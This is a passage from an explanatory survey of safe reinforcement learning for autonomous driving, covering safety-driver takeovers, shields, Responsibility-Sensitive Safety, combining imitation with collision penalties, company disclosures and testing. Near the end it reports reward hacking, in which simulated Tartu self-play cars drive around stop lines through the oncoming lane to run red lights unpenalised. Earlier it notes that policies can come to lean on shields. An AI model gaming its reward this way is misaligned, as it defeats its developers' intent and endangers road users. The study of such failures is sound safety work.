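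The car drove the whole road without help after 11 episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered less than 200 metres in total. The version without image compression trained for 37 minutes and still needed one intervention. For comparison, driving straight ahead at constant speed needed 11 interventions, and random steering needed 34.

Having a person in the car limits how the agent can explore. Large random changes in steering cover more situations, but small ones that soon return to normal are easier for the driver to anticipate. The driver also needed a way to cancel an episode, because if they took over to let another motorist pass, the agent would otherwise have treated its last actions as mistakes.

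The speed limit was 10 km/h and there was no traffic, so the car learned to stay in its lane rather than to avoid collisions. Rewarding only distance also lets a car do well by avoiding difficult turns. Kendall and colleagues expected the method to become less effective as the car improved, because a better driver causes fewer interventions to learn from.

Their method uses only the fact that the driver intervened. H-DSAC, by Li, Wang and colleagues, also uses what the driver did next, and it has no reward function. If the car is heading straight for a parked van and the driver steers left, H-DSAC trains the critic to give steering left a value of 1 in that situation and going straight a value of −1. It then passes these values back to earlier steps, as DQN does with a crash penalty, so that steps without an intervention also get a value.

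They tested it in the same simulator in which the unaided agents had crashed so often. DSAC is the algorithm that H-DSAC extends:

| Driver | Training steps | Steps driven by a human | Collisions in training | Collisions per test drive | Reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 0 | 45,120 | 3.92 | 44% |
| DSAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |
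| Human alone | 50,000 | 50,000 | 23 | 0.39 | 97% |

H-DSAC had about 230 times fewer collisions in training than DSAC, largely because it trained for a twentieth of the time. Per step, it had 12 times fewer. A person did 30% of the driving during H-DSAC's training, and its total of 32 collisions is not far above the 23 that the human had when driving alone.

Li, Wang and colleagues then trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University for 100,000 steps, or 2.8 hours. Takeovers became rarer until about halfway through, when the researchers added harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Takeovers rose, then fell again. After 80,000 steps the vehicle completed its route without help, and it later drove a second route it hadn't trained on. The researchers report no collision rate for the real vehicle, and tests on two campus routes couldn't have established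 one.

The main drawback of human supervision is that someone has to watch every second of training. This gets harder as the car improves, because people are bad at staying alert for something that almost never happens.

### What a takeover hides

When a driver takes over to prevent a crash, the agent can't learn whether it would have crashed without the takeover. For example, if the driver brakes as the car closes in on a cyclist, the recording is the same whether the policy was about to brake by itself or would have hit the cyclist at full speed.

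If the reward only penalizes collisions and the safety driver prevents all of them, the agent never receives the penalty and has no incentive to avoid collisions. So the developer has to penalize takeovers, or stop all reward once one happens, as Kendall and colleagues did. But then a takeover that prevents a scratched bumper counts the same as one that prevents a death, and the agent learns what triggers a takeover rather than what causes crashes. It also gets no practice at emergency braking, because the safety driver always does it.

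One way to estimate what would have happened without a human's intervention is to simulate it. *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025) describes a framework that does this to judge whether the intervention helped. The accuracy of that judgment depends on how realistically the simulation models other road users' reactions.

Drivers can also take over at the wrong time. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,162 takeovers in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Obstacle avoidance accounted for 22% of them. Some drivers took over when the car's plan was fine. Others corrected a real mistake too late, and a policy that copies those corrections learns to react late.

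To fix this, they shifted each human correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and added variations of the car's own plans. A separate network, trained on normal driving and the moments before takeovers, scored all of these paths. If one scored clearly higher than what the car had actually done in the six seconds before a takeover, the policy trained on that path instead. This happened in about a third of cases.

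They tested the new policy in 587 difficult scenes they had reconstructed from other takeovers. It got through 81.6% of them without a failure such as a collision, compared with 75.3% for a policy that copied the recordings directly and 70.9% for the original policy. Copying the recordings made the policy slightly worse than the original when other cars cut in. In a separate comparison, most of the gain appeared only when they included shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds, which suggests many corrections were very late.

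The other cars in these tests followed their recorded paths whatever the policy did, so the success rates are only approximate. The method has no reward or collision penalty. It improves the human examples. A developer could also use the improved examples in reinforcement learning, but Ren and colleagues didn't test that.

### Shields that check and replace

A shield is software that does the safety driver's job. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines it as a function that labels every action in every situation as safe (1) or unsafe (0). The policy can choose only among the safe actions, and if there are none, a default policy takes over.

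Baheri and colleagues used a simple version in the highway simulator described earlier. At each step, the agent proposes an action and the shield checks whether

gap − T × closing speed > minimum gap

where T is a minimum time to collision. If the condition holds, the car carries out the action. If not, the shield replaces it with hard braking, normal braking or keeping the same speed, depending on how soon a collision would happen.

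With made-up values of 3 seconds for T and 5 metres for the minimum gap, a car 18 metres behind a truck and closing at 5 m/s fails the check, because the gap would shrink to 3 metres within T. The time to collision is 3.6 seconds, so the shield might choose normal braking. The agent stores the action it first proposed with a large penalty, so it can learn that the action was bad without a crash.

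Baheri and colleagues argue that a fixed rule like this isn't enough, because other drivers behave in too many different ways. It can also restrict the car unnecessarily. A rule based only on the current gap and closing speed doesn't account for a van that is about to cut in.

### Shields with a proof

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield that accounts for the later consequences of each action. The developer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", and supplies a rough model of how the world can respond to each action. An algorithm then treats driving as a game in which the world always responds in the worst way the model allows. It finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

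The paper's main example is a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The tank holds 100 litres, and the inflow is at most 2 litres a second. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it could add 6 litres before it can be closed. The shield is computed from these rules and forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Similarly, a shield for a car heading towards a cliff would make it brake long before the edge.

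Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every violation as long as the model is right, and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, according to the model, the environment could then force a violation. The agent can use any learning algorithm and explore freely among the permitted actions.

Tests in small artificial worlds suggest that shielding can help learning as well as safety. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. With a shield, it earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents, while an unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but had accidents throughout training.

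Shields can also make an agent perform worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle that has to reach a goal before it runs out of fuel. The shield sends the vehicle back to refuel whenever it risks going too far. In short episodes, the shielded agent may never reach the goal, while an unshielded agent often gets there by taking the risk. In driving, a shield could similarly keep a car waiting indefinitely for a safe gap at a junction.

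### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The algorithm for the water tank had to examine a game with 602 states. A road with ten moving vehicles has far too many states to examine this way, unless the developer simplifies it drastically. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead gives rules for each pair of road users, with a proof that following them is enough to avoid collisions. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim of RSS as rules that guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem.

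It starts from five common-sense principles. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way. The driver should also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident whenever possible without causing another.

When one car follows another, the rule uses the safe-gap formula described earlier as a measure of danger. The gap is the distance the rear car covers while reacting and braking, minus the front car's stopping distance.

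Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The 2017 paper leaves the other values to regulators, so this example assumes that the car behind takes 0.5 seconds to react, accelerates at a rate a of up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at a rate b of at least 4 m/s². The car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

- While it reacts, the car behind covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
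- It then needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The car in front stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is two seconds of driving.

RSS also specifies what the car must do when the gap becomes too short. During the reaction time, the car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is unsafe.

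When the gap stops being safe, it is still just long enough for the car to react and stop, because the formula sets the minimum safe gap at that length. So the car can't hit the one in front during this response. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same proof applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. With several cars nearby, the car works out how hard it has to brake for each one and applies the hardest braking.

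*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to prove that there are no collisions in the direction of travel under this part of RSS. It also turned the verified model into code for testing simulated cars.

With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident, and they show that if everyone followed the rules, there would be none. The car could still be hit by others. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, it can't prevent its neighbours from swerving into it.

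### Learning the goals and fixing the rules

A shield corrects a policy that controls the car directly. In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead proposed giving the learned policy less to control, to address the variance problem described earlier.

The learned part outputs Desires, which consist of a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby car (give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it). A trajectory planner, which involves no learning, turns the Desires into a path for the next second. To give way to a car, for example, it favours paths that reach the crossing point at least half a second after that car. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another car should be at about the same time. A poor choice of Desires can make the drive slow or awkward, but the planner should still prevent a crash.

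Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used the example of a double merge, where traffic arrives from two roads and many drivers want to cross to the other side. They first trained the policy to imitate human drivers. Then they divided the simulated cars into two groups, trained one group against the other, and swapped the roles over ten rounds. They call this a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. The demonstration used proprietary software and included no comparison with other approaches, so it gives no evidence that their design is safer than a single policy trained with a large penalty for collisions.

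These constraints can also allow a path that is clear for one second but ends where a collision is unavoidable, because a car at 60 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² takes about two seconds to stop. The safe distance in RSS avoids this problem because it covers the whole stop.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee proved for a shield holds only while the world behaves as the shield's model allows. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the shield automatically wins whenever the world does something that the model rules out, and no proof would be possible without this condition.

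In the RSS example, suppose the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops in 20 metres rather than 25, and in the worst case the car behind hits it at 23 km/h. If the car in front brakes as expected but the software takes a second to detect the braking instead of half a second, the impact speed is 41 km/h. The formula doesn't protect a pedestrian whom the sensors miss.

Developers can choose more cautious values, within limits. If the formula assumes the car in front can stop instantly, the safe gap at 72 km/h grows from 40 to 65 metres. In heavy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the car would have to brake each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to decide which assumptions are reasonable.

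A shield with known assumptions can still be more reliable than a learned policy when conditions change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes a test on balancing a pole on a cart. In the original task, both the learned policy and the shielded one were always safe, but the shielded one earned less reward. When the researchers made the task longer, the learned policy almost always failed, while the shielded one remained safe every time.

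The policy can also come to depend on the shield, which hides crashes from the agent just as a human takeover does. If the agent receives the normal reward after the shield has replaced its action, an unsafe proposal can look as good as a safe one. A car could learn to drive straight at a queue of traffic because the shield always brakes in time. Penalizing blocked proposals, as Baheri and colleagues did, discourages this. But Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the finished policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

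A policy's dependence on its shield matters most when both use the same sensors. If a camera fails to detect a stopped lorry, the shield lets the car continue, and a policy that has always relied on the shield is unlikely to avoid the lorry either. A developer can reduce this dependence by first training the policy without a shield in a simulator, where it can experience crashes, and adding the shield when the policy moves to a real car.

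## Combining human demonstrations with penalties

An agent that can already drive makes fewer dangerous mistakes while it explores, and the easiest way to get one is to train it to copy human drivers. Recordings of those drivers can teach it to take a bend smoothly, which a collision penalty can't. The penalty teaches it to avoid collisions in dangerous situations that the recordings lack.

Demonstrations also save the developer from writing most of the reward. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, studied situations in which a small change requires a completely different action. For example, the agent can turn left in front of a slow oncoming car but has to stop if the car is slightly faster. They trained one policy to imitate aggressive drivers and another to imitate timid ones, then used PPO to learn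 when to switch between them. The reward contained only a small loss for every time step and a very large one for a collision. It didn't need a term for smoothness because the human drivers already drove smoothly.

In simulated near-accidents, the combination was safer and more efficient than imitation alone or either driving style on its own. But a car that can only switch between two styles has no good option when both would lead to a crash. Later methods use rewards to change the driving itself.

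### The joint objective

The simplest way to combine the two is to add them together:

maximise over π: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + λ × E_D[log π(a | s)]

Here π is the policy. The first term is the expected return from drives in a simulator. The second is an average over the recorded data D, where s is a situation a human driver faced and a is what the driver did. If the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, log π(a | s) is 0 when the policy is certain to do what the human did, −0.69 when the probability is 50%, and −4.6 when it is 1%.

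The weight λ sets how much imitation counts relative to return. This λ is different from the multiplier λ in constrained training. With λ = 0, training is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a very large λ, it is almost pure imitation. In between, halving the probability of the human's action throughout the data lowers the objective by 0.69λ points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the expected return by more than that. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. A collision penalty that works well with one value of λ may therefore be too weak with another.

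The balance between the imitation and reward terms also varies by situation. Both affect the policy when the recordings contain thousands of comparable examples. With no such examples, the policy depends mostly on the reward, although the network may still apply behavior it learned in situations that look similar.

### Waymo's 2022 study

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used this objective at Waymo with more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. To their knowledge, nobody had combined imitation and reinforcement learning on so much real driving. They cut the recordings into ten-second segments and alternated eight reinforcement learning updates with one imitation update.

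Their reward had only two parts, both based on distances in metres:

collision reward = min(distance to the nearest vehicle − 1, 0)

off-road reward = −1 − d, limited to between −2 and 0

Here d is the car's distance past the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is still on the road. A car 0.4 metres from a parked van loses 0.6 points at every step. A car at the road's edge loses 1 point, and a car a metre or more beyond it loses 2. A car that stands still in a safe place gets 0, the same as one that drives perfectly, so the car has to learn to keep moving from the demonstrations.

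The discount factor was 0.92. If the car acted 15 times a second, the rate at which the recordings were sampled, a penalty kept 29% of its weight one second in advance and 8% two seconds in advance. The penalties would then have taught the car mostly how to handle the last moments before a collision, and it would have relied on imitation to learn to anticipate danger earlier.

To find difficult scenes, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove a segment again in simulation. People had labelled 5,600 examples with a collision or near miss and 80,000 without. The researchers then used the classifier to rank 4 million other segments and took the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% for training and testing.

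The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest 10%. A failure is a segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road at least once. MGAIL is a stronger form of imitation that trains the policy in a simulator, so the policy can learn to recover from its own small errors.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, general test set | Distance covered, relative to the human |
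|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than plain imitation. On the general test set, it did slightly worse than MGAIL, but the difference could be due to chance. These results fit the idea that rewards help most where examples are scarce.

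The combined policy also covered about 9% less distance than MGAIL, and a slower car has fewer chances to hit something. Lower speed can't fully explain its fewer failures, though, because the policy trained only on rewards was even slower and failed more often. The reward-only policy also swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one scene it slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind, while the combined policy kept its speed and got through. In a separate experiment, a small reward for progress made the combined policy cover more distance without many more failures, but a large one made it less safe.

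Lu and colleagues also tried a binary reward, which was -1 for a collision or for leaving the road and zero otherwise. It led to more failures than the distance-based reward. This is consistent with the case for warning the agent before a collision, but they compared the two rewards on a small sample of the data. Like other distance-based rewards, theirs ignores speed.

Training on harder scenes helped up to a point. On the hardest 1% of test scenes, the combined method failed 3.72% of the time when trained on all of the data, 2.59% when trained on the hardest 10%, and 3.61% when trained on the hardest 1%. Plain imitation failed 9.74%, 5.79% and 7.66% of the time, respectively. The hardest 1% contained only 40,000 training segments, compared with 400,000 in the hardest 10%, so it isn't clear whether training on the hardest 1% did worse because the scenes were too unusual or because there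 were too few of them.

The main weakness of the study is that other road users replayed their recorded movements and never reacted to the car. If the car braked where the human driver had not, the vehicle behind could hit it. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of 40 failures from each method by cause. In 15 of the combined method's failures, another vehicle hit the car because the car had departed from the recording, compared with 6 of MGAIL's. Real drivers would have avoided some of these collisions, so the combined method's true advantage may be larger than 38%. But replayed traffic also can't show how real drivers would respond to a move that surprises them. In the sample, the combined method had 7 failures from straying into another lane or merging badly, while MGAIL had none.

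### Rejecting a move before making it

Guo and colleagues, from the carmaker XPENG and Johns Hopkins University, trained their policy in simulated traffic that reacted to it. A neural network trained on recordings controlled the other road users. The resulting system, CorrectionPlanner, also checks its own moves.

Every half second, the planner proposes a short movement. A separate network, the collision critic, predicts whether the movement will lead to a collision within the next few seconds. Unlike the critics described earlier, it does not predict returns. If the critic predicts a collision, the planner takes the rejected movement as an additional input and proposes a different one. This can happen up to five times before the car moves.

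The planner learned by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning, with the reward described earlier (up to 1 for progress, −1 for a collision) and a pull towards the imitation-trained policy. Separate tests show what each part contributed:

| Training | Collisions | Progress, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.34% | 95.8% |
| Imitation, with correction | 2.31% | 95.4% |
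| Imitation, then rewards, without correction | 2.21% | 95.0% |
| Imitation, then rewards, with correction | 1.68% | 94.2% |

Rewards alone reduced collisions by only about 6%, probably because the penalty was too small to matter much at this crash rate. Eliminating every remaining collision would have raised the average return by only about 0.05 points. The pull towards the imitation-trained policy also discouraged large changes.

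Correction alone helped even less. During imitation, the planner had trained on corrections only for movements that immediately caused a collision, when it is usually too late to brake. Reinforcement learning let it train on earlier corrections and their results. The full system had 29% fewer collisions than the best competing planner in reactive traffic and 20% fewer in replayed traffic.

This works well only if the planner is given its rejected movements. When Guo and colleagues instead drew another movement from the same reward-trained policy, collisions fell only to 2.09%, because the new movement was usually much like the rejected one.

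The result also depends on how sensitive the critic is. At the setting Guo and colleagues chose, it caught 74% of collisions, and 68% of its alarms were correct. A more sensitive setting caught 93% and reduced the collision rate to 1.47%, but four out of five alarms were false and progress fell to 77.5%. A less sensitive setting caught only 31% of collisions and gave about a second's warning, and the collision rate rose to 2.00%.

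### Self-play with a human anchor

Self-play, as in Gigaflow, produces skilled drivers without any human data, but they learn to coordinate with copies of themselves, so people may find their driving strange and react badly to it. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) kept self-play close to human driving by comparing the policy with a model of human drivers at every step.

The method, SPACeR, first trains a reference model on human recordings. For each simulated car, the model gives the probability that a human driver would choose each of 200 short movements. The self-play policy then maximises

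expected return − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities, π, are from the reference model's, π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all actions of π(a) × log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

The divergence is zero if the policy matches the reference model. Suppose the reference model pulls out in front of an oncoming car 1% of the time and waits the other 99%. A policy that pulls out half the time has a divergence of 1.6, so it loses 1.6β points at that step.

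Unlike a recording, the reference model can evaluate situations that no human driver was in. Its input also covers the whole scene, while the policy's input covers only what is within 50 metres. Because the reference model is needed only during training, the policy can be about 50 times smaller than the reference model.

In the main experiments, every car lost 0.75 points for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Chang and colleagues trained the policy for a billion steps and scored it on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic:

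| Method | Realism score | Distance from the real path |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with no human data | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Self-play with a weaker human anchor | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| SMART (imitation) | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
| CAT-K (imitation) | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

The best imitation model was still more realistic than SPACeR, but both imitation models collided more often, at rates of 6% and 17%.

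When Chang and colleagues also removed the reward for reaching a goal, the realism score rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.74. With only penalties, an agent without the anchor would do best by staying parked. The anchor penalizes parking on an open road because human drivers hardly ever do it, so it replaces the reward for progress.

The reference model worked much less well when it was used to give the agent extra reward for choosing likely human actions, without the KL term. This agent scored 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 of an agent with no human data. It tended to repeat the single most likely action, whereas real drivers vary.

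### Small penalties and bad human habits

An anchor can make a small collision penalty workable because most human drivers already avoid most dangerous moves. For a single decision, the policy that maximises the SPACeR objective has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(Q(a)/β)

The policy starts with the probability that a human would take each action, then raises or lowers it according to the action's expected return, Q. A smaller β gives the return more weight.

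In a made-up case, β is 0.1, the collision penalty is 0.75 and the reward for arriving is 1. Pulling out saves time worth 0.01 points but adds a 0.5% chance of a crash. A crash loses the arrival reward and incurs the penalty, so the added risk lowers the expected reward by 0.005 × 1.75 = 0.00875 points. A policy trained on the reward alone would pull out every time, for an average gain of 0.00125 points. But if human drivers pull out only once in 1,000 such cases, the anchored policy does so 1.01 times in 1,000. The penalty is still too small, but this hardly affects how the car drives.

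The same arithmetic gives worse results when human drivers handle a hazard badly. Suppose that when something blocks the road, 90% of drivers swerve and 10% brake, and that swerving causes a crash 20% of the time and braking 5%. If we count only the collision penalty of 0.75, swerving is worth 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.11 points less than braking, and the anchored policy still swerves about 74% of the time. With a penalty of 10, it would swerve about three times in a million. An anchored policy therefore still needs a large penalty in situations where people drive badly, which may well include many of the emergencies in which collisions happen.

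An anchor can also stop a car from learning to drive better than any human. If the reference model gives an evasive manoeuvre a probability of one in a million, the manoeuvre must earn about 1.4 points more than the usual response before the policy uses it half the time. That is more than the entire penalty for a collision, which is 0.75. A smaller β would help, but it would weaken the anchor everywhere, including where human habits are safer than the behaviour the reward encourages.

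Some evidence suggests that an anchored policy can be more realistic than its reference model. When Chang and colleagues used a small reference model with a realism score of 0.64, the policy scored 0.73. However, a more realistic policy isn't necessarily safer. Chang and colleagues found recordings in which sensor errors made cars appear to collide, and the challenge gave higher scores to simulated cars that repeated the collision than to those that avoided it. A reference model trained on such recordings could learn to imitate these false collisions, so a developer should remove them before training.

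### Rewards for large driving models

Since about 2025, researchers have applied the same approach to much larger models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The model writes a short explanation of its next action, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, and then outputs a path for about the next 6.4 seconds. Before reinforcement learning, it learned from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries.

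In that stage, the model produces several explanations and paths for the same scene. The algorithm compares each one's reward with the group's average and makes the better ones more likely. The average is a baseline for that scene, so one good path can stand out even when most of the others are bad. But if none of the paths collides, the model learns nothing from the collision penalty in that scene.

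The reward depends on how good the explanation is, which another AI model grades from 0 to 5, and on whether the path matches the explanation. It also penalizes collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its imitation-trained version. Because this stage takes a lot of compute, the researchers concentrated on scenes where the model gave high probability to paths that earned low rewards, and mixed in a similar number of random scenes.

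They tested the effect of each reward on a version with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Close encounters | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 2.12 m |
| Plus reward for explanations | 5.8% | 2.19 m |
| Plus reward for matching path and explanation | 6.2% | 1.92 m |
| Plus safety reward | 3.7% | 1.94 m |

Adding the safety reward cut close encounters by 40% and left the distance between the planned and human paths almost unchanged. The model apparently became safer while still driving like a human. But the researchers checked planned paths against the recorded movements of other vehicles, so these figures don't show what would happen if the model drove the car and other people responded.

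Tests on real cars are still small. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gave an end-to-end driving model further training and tested it on a full-size vehicle. The original model completed one of five hazard trials without the safety driver braking, and the best retrained version completed four. With five trials each, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. None of the versions brought the car to a complete stop.

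### What companies disclose

Tesla is the most explicit of the large companies about using rewards in a product. In its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), Tesla told investors that it had upgraded the reinforcement learning stage in version 14.3 of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), to handle rare situations better. The release notes, reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), give two examples. For small animals, Tesla trained on harder cases and added rewards for "better proactive safety". For complicated traffic lights, it used difficult examples from customers' cars. Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026) lists the same upgrade in the notes for version 14.3.8, released in August.

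Tesla describes the system differently to European regulators. In its *Article 39* dashboard, part of its case for approval, Tesla explains that the network learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving and that collision avoidance emerges from this, but doesn't mention rewards. The two accounts are compatible if Tesla trains by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning, but a regulator who read only the dashboard's explanation wouldn't know about the second stage.

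Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) discusses reinforcement learning more briefly, calling simulation with reactive traffic essential for it. Such simulation addresses the main weakness of the 2022 study. Waymo also uses reinforcement learning in a separate safety system that checks every path the car proposes and can reject it. Another AI system, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo doesn't explain how much of the driving policy itself comes from rewards, or whether its robotaxis use anything like the 2022 method.

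PlusAI, which develops self-driving lorries, gives the fullest account of its training scenarios. According to PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, its system starts from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving and then practises in traffic produced by self-play. To make conflicts more common, the company might order 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same time. A separate layer called Guardrails checks planned paths for collisions before the lorry follows one. PlusAI says its driving safety is "now moving beyond human capability", but gives no crash figures to support this.

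Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, led the 2018 experiment in which a car learned to follow a lane from a safety driver's interventions. In *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report published by Claims Journal, Wayve says its network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions and identifies safe paths through traffic. It is unclear from the report whether Wayve still trains with rewards. Nissan, which plans to use the system, told Reuters that it is hard to see how the system makes decisions.

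None of these accounts gives the size of a collision penalty, the value of a completed trip or how strongly the training favours human-like driving. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much crash risk the training would allow in exchange for progress. The companies also publish no comparison of the same system with and without its reinforcement learning stage. Fleet crash rates can't isolate the effect of that stage, because they also depend on the sensors, the safety checks and, in Tesla's supervised cars, the human driver.

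## Checking what the policy learned and how often it crashes

A policy can earn a high return through behaviour that defeats the developer's purpose in writing the reward, which is called reward hacking. Before a policy drives on public roads, someone has to check it for reward hacking and measure how often it crashes.

### Running a red light without crossing the line

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt at the University of Tartu, in Estonia, to reproduce Gigaflow's results on a map of a real city. The researchers trained on a map with 436 km of Tartu's lanes because they hope to put a self-driving car on the city's streets. A simulated car earned 0.25 points for each waypoint, with waypoints about five seconds apart, and tiny amounts for moving, keeping to the lane centre and pointing along the road. It lost points for collisions, leaving the road,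 harsh acceleration and crossing the stop line at a red light.

They trained two kinds of neural network for 8 to 10 days each on a single graphics processor. The Deep Sets network summarises everything nearby in one list of numbers and has a memory of earlier steps. The Transformer can relate each nearby object to every other but sees only the present moment. The table compares both with Gigaflow on one set of CARLA test routes:

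| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size (weights) | 596,000 | 638,000 | about 6 million |
| Simulated driving in training | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| Share of route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Driving score, out of 100 | 30 | 29 | 93 |

The driving score combines the distance completed with deductions for violations. Collisions with other road users explain little of the Transformer's low score. Over three CARLA benchmarks, it had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, broadly similar to Gigaflow's record. But it ran red lights more than 100 times as often as Gigaflow on these routes.

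The researchers watched 110 of the red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. The policy had learned from a training reward that penalized a car only for touching the line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also penalizes a car that has passed the line but isn't fully inside the intersection when the light turns red.

The other 16%, or about 18 violations, were reward hacking. On the Tartu map, a stop line covers only the lane that enters the intersection. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through the red light without a penalty. The violation count alone would not have shown this, because it counts a car that is slightly late leaving the line the same as one that runs a red light on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow had very few red-light violations with what seems to have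 been a similar reward, and the Tartu researchers don't know why.

The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common there, so the researchers left out any penalty for crossing the lines at these signs. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. Because the reward contained no rule about stop signs, the policy wasn't exploiting a badly measured one.

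To find out whether the policy used the stop lines, the researchers set up 63 scenes on the Tartu map in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy and reran the scenes, only one outcome changed. The cars were evidently settling who went first by some shared habit. That works between copies of one policy, but a human driver on the side road would expect the car on the main road to keep going.

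The policy was similarly inconsistent around pedestrians, mostly in ways that a collision count would not show. When a pedestrian used a crosswalk, the policy stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%.

### Comparing a bad drive with a corrected one

Bad behaviour can come from a flawed reward or from incomplete learning, and these need different remedies. To tell them apart, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive in which the policy did something undesirable, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the bad drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. If the corrected drive has the higher return, the reward already favours the right behaviour, and the policy more likely needs better training. The comparison between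 a crash and a parked car uses the same idea.

A rough version for the Tartu red light uses the largest penalties in that reward. Suppose a car reaches a light that will stay red for another ten seconds, and we add up its rewards over the next 15 seconds. The reward subtracts up to 0.25 points per second for driving against the direction of a lane and 1 point for crossing the red line.

| What the car does | Waypoints | Penalty | Return |
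|---|---|---|---|
| Goes around the line, with one second in the oncoming lane | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Waits for green | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Drives straight over the line | 0.75 | −1 | −0.25 |

The detour scores higher than waiting, which is a loophole. The researchers propose an additional penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red. With a 1-point penalty, the detour would score −0.50 and waiting would be the best choice.

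Whether waiting or taking the detour earns more reward depends on how the calculation treats time. Without discounting, if both cars reached the last waypoint, they would collect the same waypoint rewards and the waiting car would finish 0.25 points ahead. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a ten-second wait cuts the value of all later waypoints by 63%, which can easily make the detour worthwhile. The comparison therefore has to use the same discounting and time limits as training.

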